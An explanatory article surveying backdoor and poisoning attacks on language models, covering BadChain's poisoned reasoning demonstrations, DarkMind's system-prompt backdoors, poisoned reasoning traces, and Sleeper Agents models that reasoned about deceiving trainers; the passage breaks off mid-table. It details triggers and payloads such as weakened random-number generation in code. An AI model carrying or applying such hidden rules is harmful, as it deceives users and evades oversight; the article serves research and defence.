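# Backdoor attacks on language models through explanations, other languages and chains of thought

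## What a backdoor is and where it can enter a language model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a particular signal appears in the input. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, around 2017, and applied the idea to text soon afterwards.

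The signal is called the trigger, and what the model does in response, such as giving a wrong answer or refusing, is called the payload. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering some of the training data or some of the examples in a prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker has altered. Early triggers were rare words or odd strings of characters. Later ones include whole sentences, topics, writing styles and cues that cross languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers as "a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string".

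### A toy backdoor, with numbers

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker has altered 100 of the 10,000 labelled training reviews, so the poisoning rate is 1%. The attacker added a nonsense word, "vellinook", to each of the 100 and labelled them all positive, regardless of their content.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write what happens next as a single sum. Training looks for the parameters θ that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over the data:

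L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x\*; θ), y_b)

Here x is an untouched review and y is its true label; x\* is a review containing the trigger and y_b is the label the attacker wants; f is the classifier and L is the penalty for a wrong output. Reducing one term hardly interferes with reducing the other, because "Vellinook" never occurs in an untouched review. The classifier can learn to output the attacker's label when it sees that word without getting worse at anything else.

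Now the company tests the result against a twin that it trained on clean data. All the counts are invented.

| Test | Backdoored classifier | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary reviews (half negative): correct labels | 930 (93.0%) | 935 (93.5%) |
| 500 negative reviews with "vellinook" added: labelled positive | 480 (96.0%) | 36 (7.2%) |
| 500 negative reviews with a different nonsense word added: labelled negative | 462 (92.4%) | 464 (92.8%) |

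The first row gives clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The two classifiers differ by half a percentage point, too little to raise suspicion. The second row gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, which is 480 out of 500, or 96%. The third row is a check on precision, which some papers call near-trigger accuracy, and shows that the rule responds to one word rather than to nonsense in general.

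The ASR depends heavily on which reviews are counted. The test used only negative reviews, because a model without a backdoor would also label most positive reviews positive. If the company had put the word into all 1,000 reviews, the clean twin would have labelled about 506 of them positive (470 correctly and 36 by mistake), giving it an "ASR" of 51% even though it has no backdoor.

Outside classification, each payload needs its own definition of success. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoors in multilingual models, uses three. For a hateful sentence, it counts responses that contain the sentence, and for a planted brand name, responses that mention the brand. For refusals, it translates the responses into English and has a model judge them. A 90% ASR for refusals therefore isn't directly comparable to a 90% ASR for hateful sentences.

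Both metrics miss some payloads. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the Findings of ACL 2026, gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model reason at enormous length and then answer correctly. Clean accuracy stays high and the ASR for wrong answers stays near zero, even though the attacker has succeeded in running up the victim's computing bill.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

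Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Often these are instructions paired with good responses, and the process is then called instruction tuning. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, or it can leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. In LoRA, a common method, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix W that it adapts, so the model runs with W + AB instead of W. The adapter is a small file that people can easily share.

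Prompting with demonstrations doesn't change the model's parameters. The user or an application puts a few solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. A prompt can elicit these steps with demonstrations that include them, and newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write them without any demonstrations. The model then uses the trace as part of the text from which it produces its answer, so a bad step can lead to a bad conclusion.

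Multilingual training fits one set of parameters to examples from many languages. Sharing parameters lets a model apply in one language what it learned in another, so a backdoor learned in one language can also work in others.

### Who can reach what

An attacker with access to the prompt can add demonstrations or alter the question. The person who writes a prompt is normally the one who wants a good answer, but others may be able to tamper with it. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe an attack through worked examples in the prompt and name two possible attackers: a third-party service that sells ready-made prompts, and an interceptor who has compromised the chatbot or a tool that formats its input. Neither needs to see the training data or the weights, so they can attack commercial models that are available only through an interface.

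The system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. Poisoned text there reaches every user of the application and stays until someone edits it. The plausible attackers are people who write or supply the prompt, whether an insider at the developer, a vendor of templates, or someone who publishes a customised assistant. Hu and colleagues list attacks on both developers' system prompts and the instructions inside customised assistants.

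A public training set is open to far more people, but each of them has little control over what gets in. For fine-tuning data, He and colleagues point to collaborative annotation projects, where volunteers write the examples. For pretraining data, the entry point is the web itself. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text planted in open comment sections reaches the training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three shares gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, which is small, but 0.13% of a web crawl is still more documents than Wikipedia contributes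 to the same kind of corpus. The estimate depends on one set of filters, and the same analysis found that advertisements, another way to get text onto other people's pages, hardly reach the training data.

An attacker with access to the weights has the most control. Whoever trains the model has this access, and so does anyone who uploads a modified model for others to download. Zhao and colleagues note that limited computing budgets push users towards open models and outsourced training, which means trusting strangers with the weights. Li and colleagues add two intermediate cases. In the first, someone publishes a backdoored adapter and waits for others to merge it into their own models. In the second, a customer of a commercial fine-tuning service uploads poisoned data without seeing the weights. This puts at risk whoever later uses the customer's model, or the customer, if a supplier prepared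 the data.

Li and colleagues exclude prompt attacks from their scope because these attacks don't change the model's parameters. Whether to call a poisoned prompt a "backdoor" is partly a matter of taste. It fits the definition, since it gives the model a hidden rule that a trigger activates and the model otherwise behaves normally. Most of the literature on reasoning uses the word this way.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

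Until recently, researchers studying pretraining assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that mostly grew in proportion to the model. Each corpus held 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The payload was random text, which the model was meant to produce after the trigger.

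Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to implant the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Training on 100 was not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

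The widely cited figure of 250 documents is for a gibberish payload, which is about the easiest there is. Further clean training weakened another of the study's backdoors, which switched the output from English to German, and the study did not test whether any backdoor survives the full post-training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harder payload, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's machine. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived clean post-training. With 2,500 documents, ten times the earlier figure, it fired on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even when a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. That result comes from a single training run. A few hundred documents can therefore be enough for a simple behaviour, but nobody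 has shown that they are enough for a complicated one.

The two results on survival also differ on the effect of model size. In the agent experiments, the ASR rose with model size, up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned data to shift a model's preference between two companies, found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in a 709-million-parameter model. The difference may arise because the agent payload was a fixed command produced on a trigger, while Graf and colleagues' was a general preference with no trigger, but the effect of size on persistence is still an open question.

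### Trigger, poison and payload can sit in three different places

Papers tend to name a backdoor after the part that is new. "Reasoning backdoor" may mean that the attacker altered worked reasoning, that the model's reasoning goes wrong, or that the model skips reasoning. It helps to ask separately where the trigger appears when someone uses the model, where the attacker planted the poison, and where the payload appears.

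| Backdoor | Where the trigger sits | Where the attacker planted the poison | Where the payload shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier | The review | Labelled training reviews | The label |
| Reasoning, through the prompt | The user's question | Worked examples in the prompt | An added reasoning step, then the answer |
| Reasoning, through training | Usually the user's question | Reasoning traces in fine-tuning data | The trace (its content, its length or its absence), often the answer too |
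| Rationale | Usually the user's question | Explanations attached to training examples or demonstrations | The answer, sometimes the explanation |
| Cross-lingual transfer | A request in one language | Instruction data in another language | The response to that request |
| Language as trigger | The language, or mix of languages, of the request | Training examples that tie that language to the payload | Whatever the attacker chose |

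Language can occupy any of the three columns. It can be where the poison enters, as in the transfer attacks of He and colleagues, which alter the data of one or two languages and then trigger the model in others. It can also be the trigger. In the English-to-German backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the trigger is an ordinary phrase and the payload is the change of language. All three could be called a "language backdoor", but they need different defences.

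A check on user input covers only the trigger column, and an audit of training data covers only the poison column. The audit will miss a poisoned prompt, because the prompt isn't in the training data. With cross-lingual transfer, inspecting all the French data won't reveal the poison, because it is in the Vietnamese data.

### Associative, passive and active backdoors

Hu and colleagues' survey instead sorts reasoning backdoors by what happens to the model's reasoning. A backdoor is associative if it bypasses reasoning, either because the trigger leads straight to the output, as in the toy classifier, or because it makes a reasoning model answer without thinking. A backdoor that works through reasoning is passive if the model follows an explicit rule or instruction from the attacker, as in the attack that makes a model overthink. Otherwise it is active, meaning that the attacker supplies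 poisoned examples and the model generalises a flawed pattern from them to new questions, as in BadChain.

The distinction between passive and active attacks matters for defence. A check that reads the reasoning trace has little evidence to examine when the backdoor is associative, since the trace may be missing or look innocent. But the distinction is hard to apply. The survey classifies one attack that poisons demonstrations to flip a classifier's output as passive, and another, ICLAttack, as active. By the survey's own comparison, both need only black-box access, use a handful of demonstrations in the user's prompt, and aim to change a classification. An outside tester who sees the same examples go in and the same wrong labels come out can't easily tell whether the model "follows a rule" or "generalises a pattern", because that depends on the model's internals.

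The active class also includes attacks with no trigger, such as prompts that recover knowledge a developer tried to erase from a model. These are attacks on reasoning, but not backdoors in the usual sense. The survey gives ASRs of around 95% for associative attacks, 80–95% for passive and 60–90% for active. These are approximate best results from separate papers on separate tasks, so they are weak evidence of which class is most dangerous.

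The scheme's three classes don't distinguish backdoors by which language the attacker poisoned, which language triggers the backdoor, or whether the two are the same. A cross-lingual backdoor with a fixed hateful sentence as its payload would presumably count as associative, like the toy classifier, and its description would omit the difference between languages that makes it hard to find.

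## Poisoned worked examples in the prompt

The best-known backdoor planted through worked examples is BadChain, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. Later studies often use it as a baseline.

### How BadChain changes an example

A clean demonstration consists of a question q, some reasoning steps x and an answer a:

d = [q, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, a]

To poison it, the attacker adds the trigger t to the question, leaves the honest steps alone, inserts one extra step x\* after them and changes the answer to match:

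d̃ = [q, t, x₁, x₂, …, x_M, x\*, ã]

In a toy case the correct answer is 10 and the extra step multiplies by 2.1.

| Part | Clean example | Poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Two boxes hold five pens each. How many pens are there? | The same, followed by the trigger |
| Honest step | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Extra step | None | 10 × 2.1 = 21 |
| Answer | 10 | 21 |

The user's own question must also contain the trigger. The model then solves the problem and imitates the extra step, multiplying its result by 2.1. Without the trigger, it should answer normally. The payload is a rule rather than a fixed output, so a correct answer of 20 would become 42.

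Xiang and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a short string of symbols, which a spelling check or a perplexity filter (a check for improbable text) might catch. The other was a phrase of a few rare words that doesn't change the meaning of the question.

### How well it worked on the models of 2023

The experiments covered six benchmarks. For GSM8K and ASDiv (school word problems) and MATH (competition mathematics), the payload multiplied the answer by 2.1. For CSQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it changed the answer to the next option. For StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need several facts, it gave the opposite answer. For Letter, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together, it reversed the order of the letters.

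Each model answered with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, in which the model answers each question several times (here ten) and the most common answer is used. The table averages over both methods and all six benchmarks, and the ASR also averages over both kinds of trigger.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% |
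| PaLM 2 | 66% | 87.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 58% | 76.6% |

Taking a majority vote over several answers (self-consistency) didn't help. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least as high as with a single answer in 41 of 48 combinations of model, benchmark and trigger. This makes sense, since voting removes occasional mistakes, but the extra step appeared regularly.

Accuracy on questions without the trigger usually fell very little. GPT-4 scored 90.9% on GSM8K with the poisoned examples, against 91.2% with clean ones. But GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH when the poisoned examples used the symbol trigger, a drop that a user might well notice.

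The attack needs to poison a large share of the prompt's examples. On GSM8K, Xiang and colleagues poisoned four of the eight examples for GPT-4, and all eight for GPT-3.5 with the symbol trigger. These rates are far higher than in the pretraining attacks of Souly and colleagues, but a prompt holds only a handful of examples. The attack can also depend on the trigger's position. The examples had the trigger at the end of the question, and when Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle of the user's question, GPT-4's ASR on GSM8K fell from 97% to 6%. On StrategyQA, moving it made no difference.

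### What the extra step contributes

Xiang and colleagues compared BadChain with two versions of an earlier attack, which added the trigger and changed the answer but left out the extra step. One version had reasoning steps in its examples and the other had none. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest ASR for either version was 18.3%, for GPT-4 on Letter, and every other result was below 8%.

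BadChain is best compared with the version of the earlier attack that includes reasoning steps, because their examples differ only in the extra step. On GSM8K with GPT-4, the earlier attack had an ASR of 4.8%, against 97.0% or more for BadChain. Its examples show correct working followed by an answer that doesn't fit, so the model has to infer "multiply by 2.1" from a few such mismatches, whereas BadChain's extra step writes out the rule for the model to imitate. A model therefore picks up the rule far more easily when the examples state it, though this comparison doesn't show that every attack on reasoning needs a visible step.

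Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase. With BadChain's examples, the replies usually described a special operation added to the standard calculation. When the examples lacked the extra step, the phrase had no significant role in the replies. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how it reached an answer, but these accounts are consistent with the ASR results. In one case where the attack failed, GPT-4 applied the rule and got 126%, rejected that as impossible in context and kept the unmodified answer.

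### An attack can succeed without producing the intended answer

BadChain's ASR counts a response as a success when the extra step appears in it, even if the final number isn't the one the attacker intended. The stricter ASRt counts only responses with the exact target answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10, but the model miscalculates and gets 12, then applies the extra step of multiplying by 2.1 and answers 25.2. The response counts towards the ASR because it includes the extra step, but not towards the ASRt, because the target was 21.

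The gap between ASR and ASRt can be very large. On MATH with the phrase trigger, Llama 2 had an ASR of 89.1% and an ASRt of 6.7%, because it wrote the extra step almost every time but often had the wrong number to multiply. GPT-4 had an ASR of 95.3% and an ASRt of 47.7% on the same test. ASR is the better guide if the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong, but ASRt matters more if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Measured by ASRt, BadChain was much less reliable on hard problems than the headline averages suggest.

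ASRt has its own flaw on yes/no questions, where any wrong answer is also the target answer. Without the extra step, PaLM 2's ASRt on StrategyQA was 42.4%, but with the same poisoned examples, PaLM 2 got 39.4% of the questions wrong even with no trigger.

### Scrambling the examples as a defence

Xiang and colleagues tested two defences that break the link between the extra step and the altered answer. "Shuffle" randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each example. "Shuffle++" randomly reorders all the words in those steps, which makes the reasoning gibberish but leaves the question and answer readable. The results below are for GPT-4 with the symbol trigger. Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracy with unpoisoned examples, so it shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

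| Benchmark | ASR: no defence | ASR: steps shuffled | ASR: words shuffled | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: steps shuffled | Clean accuracy: words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
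| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defence is adequate. That is clearly right for arithmetic, since a defence that loses almost 38 points of accuracy on GSM8K is worse than having no examples you can trust. But on CSQA and StrategyQA, word shuffling nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by less than four points. GPT-4 seems to have needed the worked reasoning much less on those tasks. If so, a defender could probably get the same protection more simply by deleting the reasoning from the examples or writing new examples.

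Shuffling also depends on the poison being in the examples. Later defences such as Critical-CoT and TraceGuard work on the model's reasoning rather than scrambling the prompt.

### DarkMind moves the poison into an assistant's instructions

Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people publish customised assistants, each of which is a general model with its own system prompt. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that a malicious developer writes into that prompt. The backdoor works without worked examples or changes to the user's question.

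The trigger in DarkMind appears in the model's own reasoning. For instance, an attacker can instruct the model to do a different calculation whenever an addition comes up. A question about apples and oranges may contain no plus sign or anything else suspicious, but the model's working will contain an addition. Some rules take effect as soon as the trigger appears. Others require the model to solve the problem normally first, then check whether the trigger appeared and alter the result if it did.

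Guo and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. They measured how accurately the model recognises the trigger, using an F1 score, which penalises both missed triggers and false alarms. They also measured the attack's success rate once the trigger has been activated, which they call ASRt, although BadChain uses that name for a different measure. On GSM8K, for a rule that swaps one arithmetic operation for another, ASRt was 94.5% for GPT-4o and 100% for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point for GPT-4o and not at all for o1.

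Some of these figures may overstate the attack's effect because, for two of the three arithmetic rules, any wrong answer counts as a success, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. Llama 3 got about 78% of the MATH questions wrong with no attack, so its reported ASRt of 50.4% for the operation-swapping rule can't be evidence that the attack worked. The results for o1 on GSM8K are more convincing because the model made no mistakes on the clean sample.

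Addition is also a strange choice for a secret trigger because it is common in ordinary arithmetic, so a user who tries a few sums might quickly notice the errors. Guo and colleagues address this by choosing which opening questions the assistant suggests. The trigger appeared in 23% of questions selected at random and 4% of those selected by their method. This protects the backdoor from users who click on a suggestion, but not from those who type their own questions. Their code-generation demonstration is closer to a useful attack. It activates only when the reasoning mentions security-related words, and then substitutes a weaker random-number generator in code that still runs.

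Neither shuffling defence applies to DarkMind, because there are no poisoned examples to shuffle. Guo and colleagues instead compared the words in an assistant's replies with those of an unmodified assistant. The backdoored replies differed noticeably, partly because they showed more intermediate working. A variant of the attack removed most of that difference while lowering ASRt on CSQA only from 67.2% to 64.5%. Word statistics alone would therefore not stop an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs around it.

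### Wrong reasoning with the right answer

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, study a wider class of attacks on standing instructions. Some are blunt, such as an instruction to lower every score the application gives. Their most interesting attack uses worked examples with faulty reasoning but correct answers.

A worked example might ask whether 9.8 or 9.7 is larger. The reasoning treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers and reaches the correct answer because 8 is greater than 7. If the model applies the same method to 7.8 and 7.18, it compares 8 with 18 and chooses the wrong number. Someone who checks only the answers in the examples will miss this flaw, but would find a problem with BadChain's examples because their answers are wrong.

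Whether these attacks are backdoors depends on how loosely one reads "trigger". The faulty method gives wrong answers only for certain pairs of numbers, so you could call that type of question the trigger. The instruction to lower every score has no trigger, so it is ordinary sabotage. Guo and Cai formally define a system prompt as poisoned if at least one user prompt gets a different output than it would under the original system prompt. This definition covers both cases, but it is too broad to identify an attack, since a helpful revision of the system prompt would also meet it.

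Guo and Cai rate each attack as highly, partly or not effective rather than giving an ASR, so their results allow only rough comparisons. The blunt instructions worked across all the tasks and models. The faulty examples generally worked on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, worked moderately on large reasoning models and had little effect on the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and Cai class GPT-4o as a reasoning model, though it isn't one in the usual sense. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step didn't protect it. For decimal comparisons, the attack failed only when the user's prompt explained the correct method in detail.

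### Fabricated reasoning in retrieved documents

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. If an attacker can get a document into the collection and have the search select it, they can add text to the prompt without access to the user's question or the developer's instructions.

The survey by Hu and colleagues lists one attack of this type that involves reasoning, which Song and colleagues published in 2025. The attack places fabricated chains of thought in an external knowledge base to make a model accept false information. The survey gives an attack success rate of over 60% on Qwen2.5, lower than for most of the attacks it lists.

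Hu and colleagues include this among reasoning-based backdoors, but it need not have a secret trigger. A document containing a plausible false argument may mislead the model whenever someone asks about the subject. That is misinformation, and it would work in much the same way on a person who read the document. A retrieved document could carry a real backdoor if it contained a rule that stayed inactive until a particular phrase appeared in the question. Checking facts and sources can expose a false argument, but it may miss an inactive rule, which may not contain any false claims.

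### Are stronger reasoners easier to attack?

Xiang and colleagues claim that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain, but their evidence is suggestive but thin. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and attack success rate of the four models, and Llama 2 had the lowest of both. However, PaLM 2 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, despite being about ten points less accurate. They also chose the number of poisoned examples separately for each model, which weakens the comparison.

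Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) did a larger set of reruns for *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. They tested BadChain with the symbol trigger on five Llama models and concluded that larger, more capable models are more vulnerable. The table shows the ASR for four of the models and the effect of the poisoned examples on the clean accuracy of the most capable one.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B: ASR | Llama 2 70B: ASR | Llama 3 8B: ASR | Llama 3 70B: ASR | Llama 3 70B: clean accuracy before and after poisoning |
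|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 99.2% | 88.5%, then 0.9% |
| MATH | 39.0% | 45.4% | 27.0% | 38.9% | 69.0%, then 40.0% |
| ASDiv | 0.9% | 33.1% | 5.0% | 22.9% | 89.4%, then 66.5% |
| CSQA | 21.9% | 12.9% | 68.6% | 98.9% | 83.0%, then 5.4% |
| StrategyQA | 95.0% | 57.3% | 83.8% | 96.4% | 80.7%, then 25.4% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 8.8% | 52.9% | 22.7% | 41.4%, then 41.5% |

The larger Llama 3 model had the higher ASR on five of the six benchmarks. Among the Llama 2 models, the largest had a higher ASR than the smallest on three benchmarks and a lower one on the other three. On StrategyQA, the ASR fell steadily as the Llama 2 models got bigger (the 13-billion-parameter model, not shown, had an ASR of 77.3%).

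The last column is a bigger problem for the claim. Li, Huang and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on GSM8K, where they poisoned all eight examples. Clean accuracy then fell to between 0.8% and 4.0% in every model. With no clean examples for contrast, the models seem to have applied the extra step to nearly everything. This produces a high ASR, but it isn't a backdoor, because the model no longer behaves normally without the trigger. On Llama 3 70B, no benchmark combined a high ASR with intact clean accuracy. All the models had the same settings, though, and an attacker who adjusted them to Llama 3 might do better.

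The original results didn't reproduce closely either. For Llama 2 70B on CSQA, with the same share of poisoned examples, Xiang and colleagues reported an ASR of 66.4%, while Li, Huang and colleagues found 12.9%. The rerun used a compressed version of the model and the full dataset instead of a 10% sample. Li, Huang and colleagues describe their ASRs as slightly lower than the original ones and suggest compression as the cause. But a drop of more than 50 points is large, and it suggests that BadChain is sensitive to details of the set-up.

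Guo and colleagues reran BadChain twice more to compare it with their own attack, DarkMind. On GPT-4o, with a very common word as the trigger, BadChain's ASRt on StrategyQA was 52%, against 93% for DarkMind. BadChain may have had almost no effect, because the target answer was always "false", which a model with no backdoor would also give to many yes/no questions. With a single poisoned example and a rare phrase as the trigger, BadChain's ASRt was only 10%. Neither test reproduces the conditions BadChain was designed for, but they show that it needs an unusual trigger and several examples.

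DarkMind's own results support the claim better. On Letter, its ASRt was 15.4% for GPT-3.5 and 19.3% for Llama 3, compared with 94.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.1% for GPT-4o and 99.3% for o1. More capable models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, while the weaker models often recognised the trigger but couldn't carry out the altered reasoning correctly.

In Guo and Cai's tests, by contrast, large reasoning models had some resistance to the faulty examples because they often worked out the correct method, noticed that it conflicted with the examples and hesitated before answering. The smaller reasoning model also resisted, apparently because it couldn't follow the faulty reasoning. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), a study of poisoned training data, also found that models corrected themselves, with the poison reaching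 only 3.25–19.25% of final answers.

These findings may be consistent if "stronger" can mean either better at following rules or better at checking work. BadChain and DarkMind mostly add an arbitrary rule, and a model that is good at following rules will follow it. Guo and Cai's examples contradict ordinary arithmetic, which a model that checks its work may notice. None of these studies separates the two abilities in a single experiment, and none includes a model released in 2026. It is therefore plausible that stronger reasoners are more vulnerable to arbitrary rules that the prompt states clearly, but it hasn't been established that they are more vulnerable in general.

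### How realistic is access to the prompt?

An attacker who intercepts a prompt can add both BadChain's poisoned examples and its trigger, but doesn't need a backdoor, because they could change the numbers in the question or replace the answer on its way back.

The backdoor makes more sense when the attacker has access to the prompt only once. Someone who sells a prompt template, for example, can't see the buyer's later questions. The template will pass the buyer's tests as long as they don't include the trigger. But somebody then has to include the trigger in a real question, and an ordinary user is unlikely to type a phrase that the attacker chose for its rarity. Guo and colleagues' test suggests that BadChain works badly with common words, which users would be more likely to type.

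DarkMind's access assumptions are easier to meet. The attacker is the assistant's developer, so they can write its instructions legitimately and wait for users to ask questions that lead to the trigger. Guo and colleagues report that their assistant got past the platform's safety measures, though they didn't release it to the public. However, this attacker gives up control over who activates the backdoor and when.

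Guo and Cai describe several other ways to reach a system prompt, including software vulnerabilities, compromised third-party libraries, interception of network traffic and malicious applications in app stores. They argue that these familiar ways of attacking software would also work against system prompts, but they didn't test any of them or document a case in which someone else had used one. Their experiments start with the poisoned prompt already in place.

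Anyone with access to a poisoned prompt can read it, a weakness that poisoned weights don't have. DarkMind's rules are in plain language, and BadChain's GSM8K examples include an answer of 12.6 trees planted. A platform that reviews developers' instructions, or a company that reads a template before using it, has a good chance of finding the poison. But users of a customised assistant normally see only its replies.

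## Poisoned rationales and reasoning traces in training data

Poisoned training data puts a backdoor in the model's weights, where people cannot read it directly as they could a poisoned prompt. Datasets of worked reasoning are convenient for attackers because developers download them in bulk and train models to imitate them.

### How public traces get into a model

A common way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model is to fine-tune it on worked solutions, often the output of a stronger model. Each training example has a question q, a reasoning trace c and an answer r. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

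−Σ log p(cₜ | q, c₁…cₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(rₜ | q, c, r₁…rₜ₋₁)

The first part of the training loss covers the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the trace, and the second covers those of the answer. Each term penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next token. If the trace has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 100, about 98% of the terms come from the trace. Whoever writes the traces therefore has a lot of influence over how the model works through a problem. Shorter rationales enter training in the same way if the model learns to write them before its answer.

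*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists the monthly downloads of popular trace datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. OpenThoughts-114k had 76,000, Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning had 12,000 and s1K, which has only 1,000 examples, had 2,000. An attacker could publish a new dataset or an altered copy of an existing one. People who download it can compare the answers with an answer key, but the traces are much harder to check. They often run to thousands of tokens, and clean traces also contain mistakes, dead ends and changes of method, so a detour added by an attacker can look normal.

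Researchers had combined backdoors with reasoning before these datasets became popular. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models that behaved normally until the prompt gave the year as 2024. One variant also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving its trainers. The backdoor survived safety training best in that variant and in the largest models. The study tested whether safety training removes a backdoor, so the poison didn't need to be hard to find, and anyone reading the scratchpad training data would have seen the deception. Some later studies, such as *Thought Crime* (2025), again looked at what backdoored models write about their own behaviour. Others disguised the poison as ordinary problem-solving.

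### Changing the question, the trace and the answer

In the most direct design, the attacker alters the whole example by adding a trigger to the question, putting an error in the trace and changing the answer to match. BadChain's poisoned demonstrations have the same structure, but here the model learns the pattern during training.

*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used examples like this on four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The trigger is an ordinary-sounding phrase about working carefully. On Mistral 7B, the ASR was 94.4% on AQuA-RAT (algebra problems), 93.4% on StrategyQA, 88.3% on ProofNet (formal mathematics) and 77.4% on GSM8K. Mistral's clean accuracy fell by only 0.3% on average.

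As in some of DarkMind's tests, the ASR counts any wrong answer as a success, so these figures overstate the attack's effect by an amount that depends on the benchmark.

ShadowCoT also needs much more than poisoned data. The attacker finds the attention heads (the parts of the model that relate words to one another) that are most active on a particular kind of task, and trains replacement parameters for them. A separate model compares each question with the trigger phrase and switches to the replacements if the two are similar enough. Other added components then alter the model's internal activations and its choice of words as it writes. An ordinary weights file can't do all this, so the victim would apparently also have to run the attacker's code. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a poisoned dataset can do, because they assume an attacker with full control of the model.

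Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning was wrong. On GSM8K, Mistral's measured reasoning steps were wrong in 71.9% of triggered responses, and its answers were wrong in 77.4%. Some responses had a wrong answer even though every step was right, which happened more often with Llama 2 and the DeepSeek model. Training on flawed reasoning can therefore also teach the model to link the trigger directly to a wrong answer.

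*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks a different arrangement, in which a small helper model writes the reasoning and a separate model turns it into code. The attacker needs to poison only the helper, whose training examples contain a request and reasoning but no code. The attacker puts a pair of asterisks around an important word in the request as the trigger, and reverses a comparison in the reasoning as the payload. For example, a request for the largest number in a list can produce code that returns the smallest.

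Unlike BadChain's rare phrases, SABER's trigger, asterisks around a word, is one users might well type. Programmers use asterisks this way for emphasis, so some would activate the backdoor by accident. They might also notice the errors sooner.

The helper was CodeLlama 7B, which Jin and colleagues trained on 9,000 examples and tested on two sets of programming problems.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | ASR on HumanEval-CoT | ASR on OpenEval-CoT |
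|---|---|---|---|
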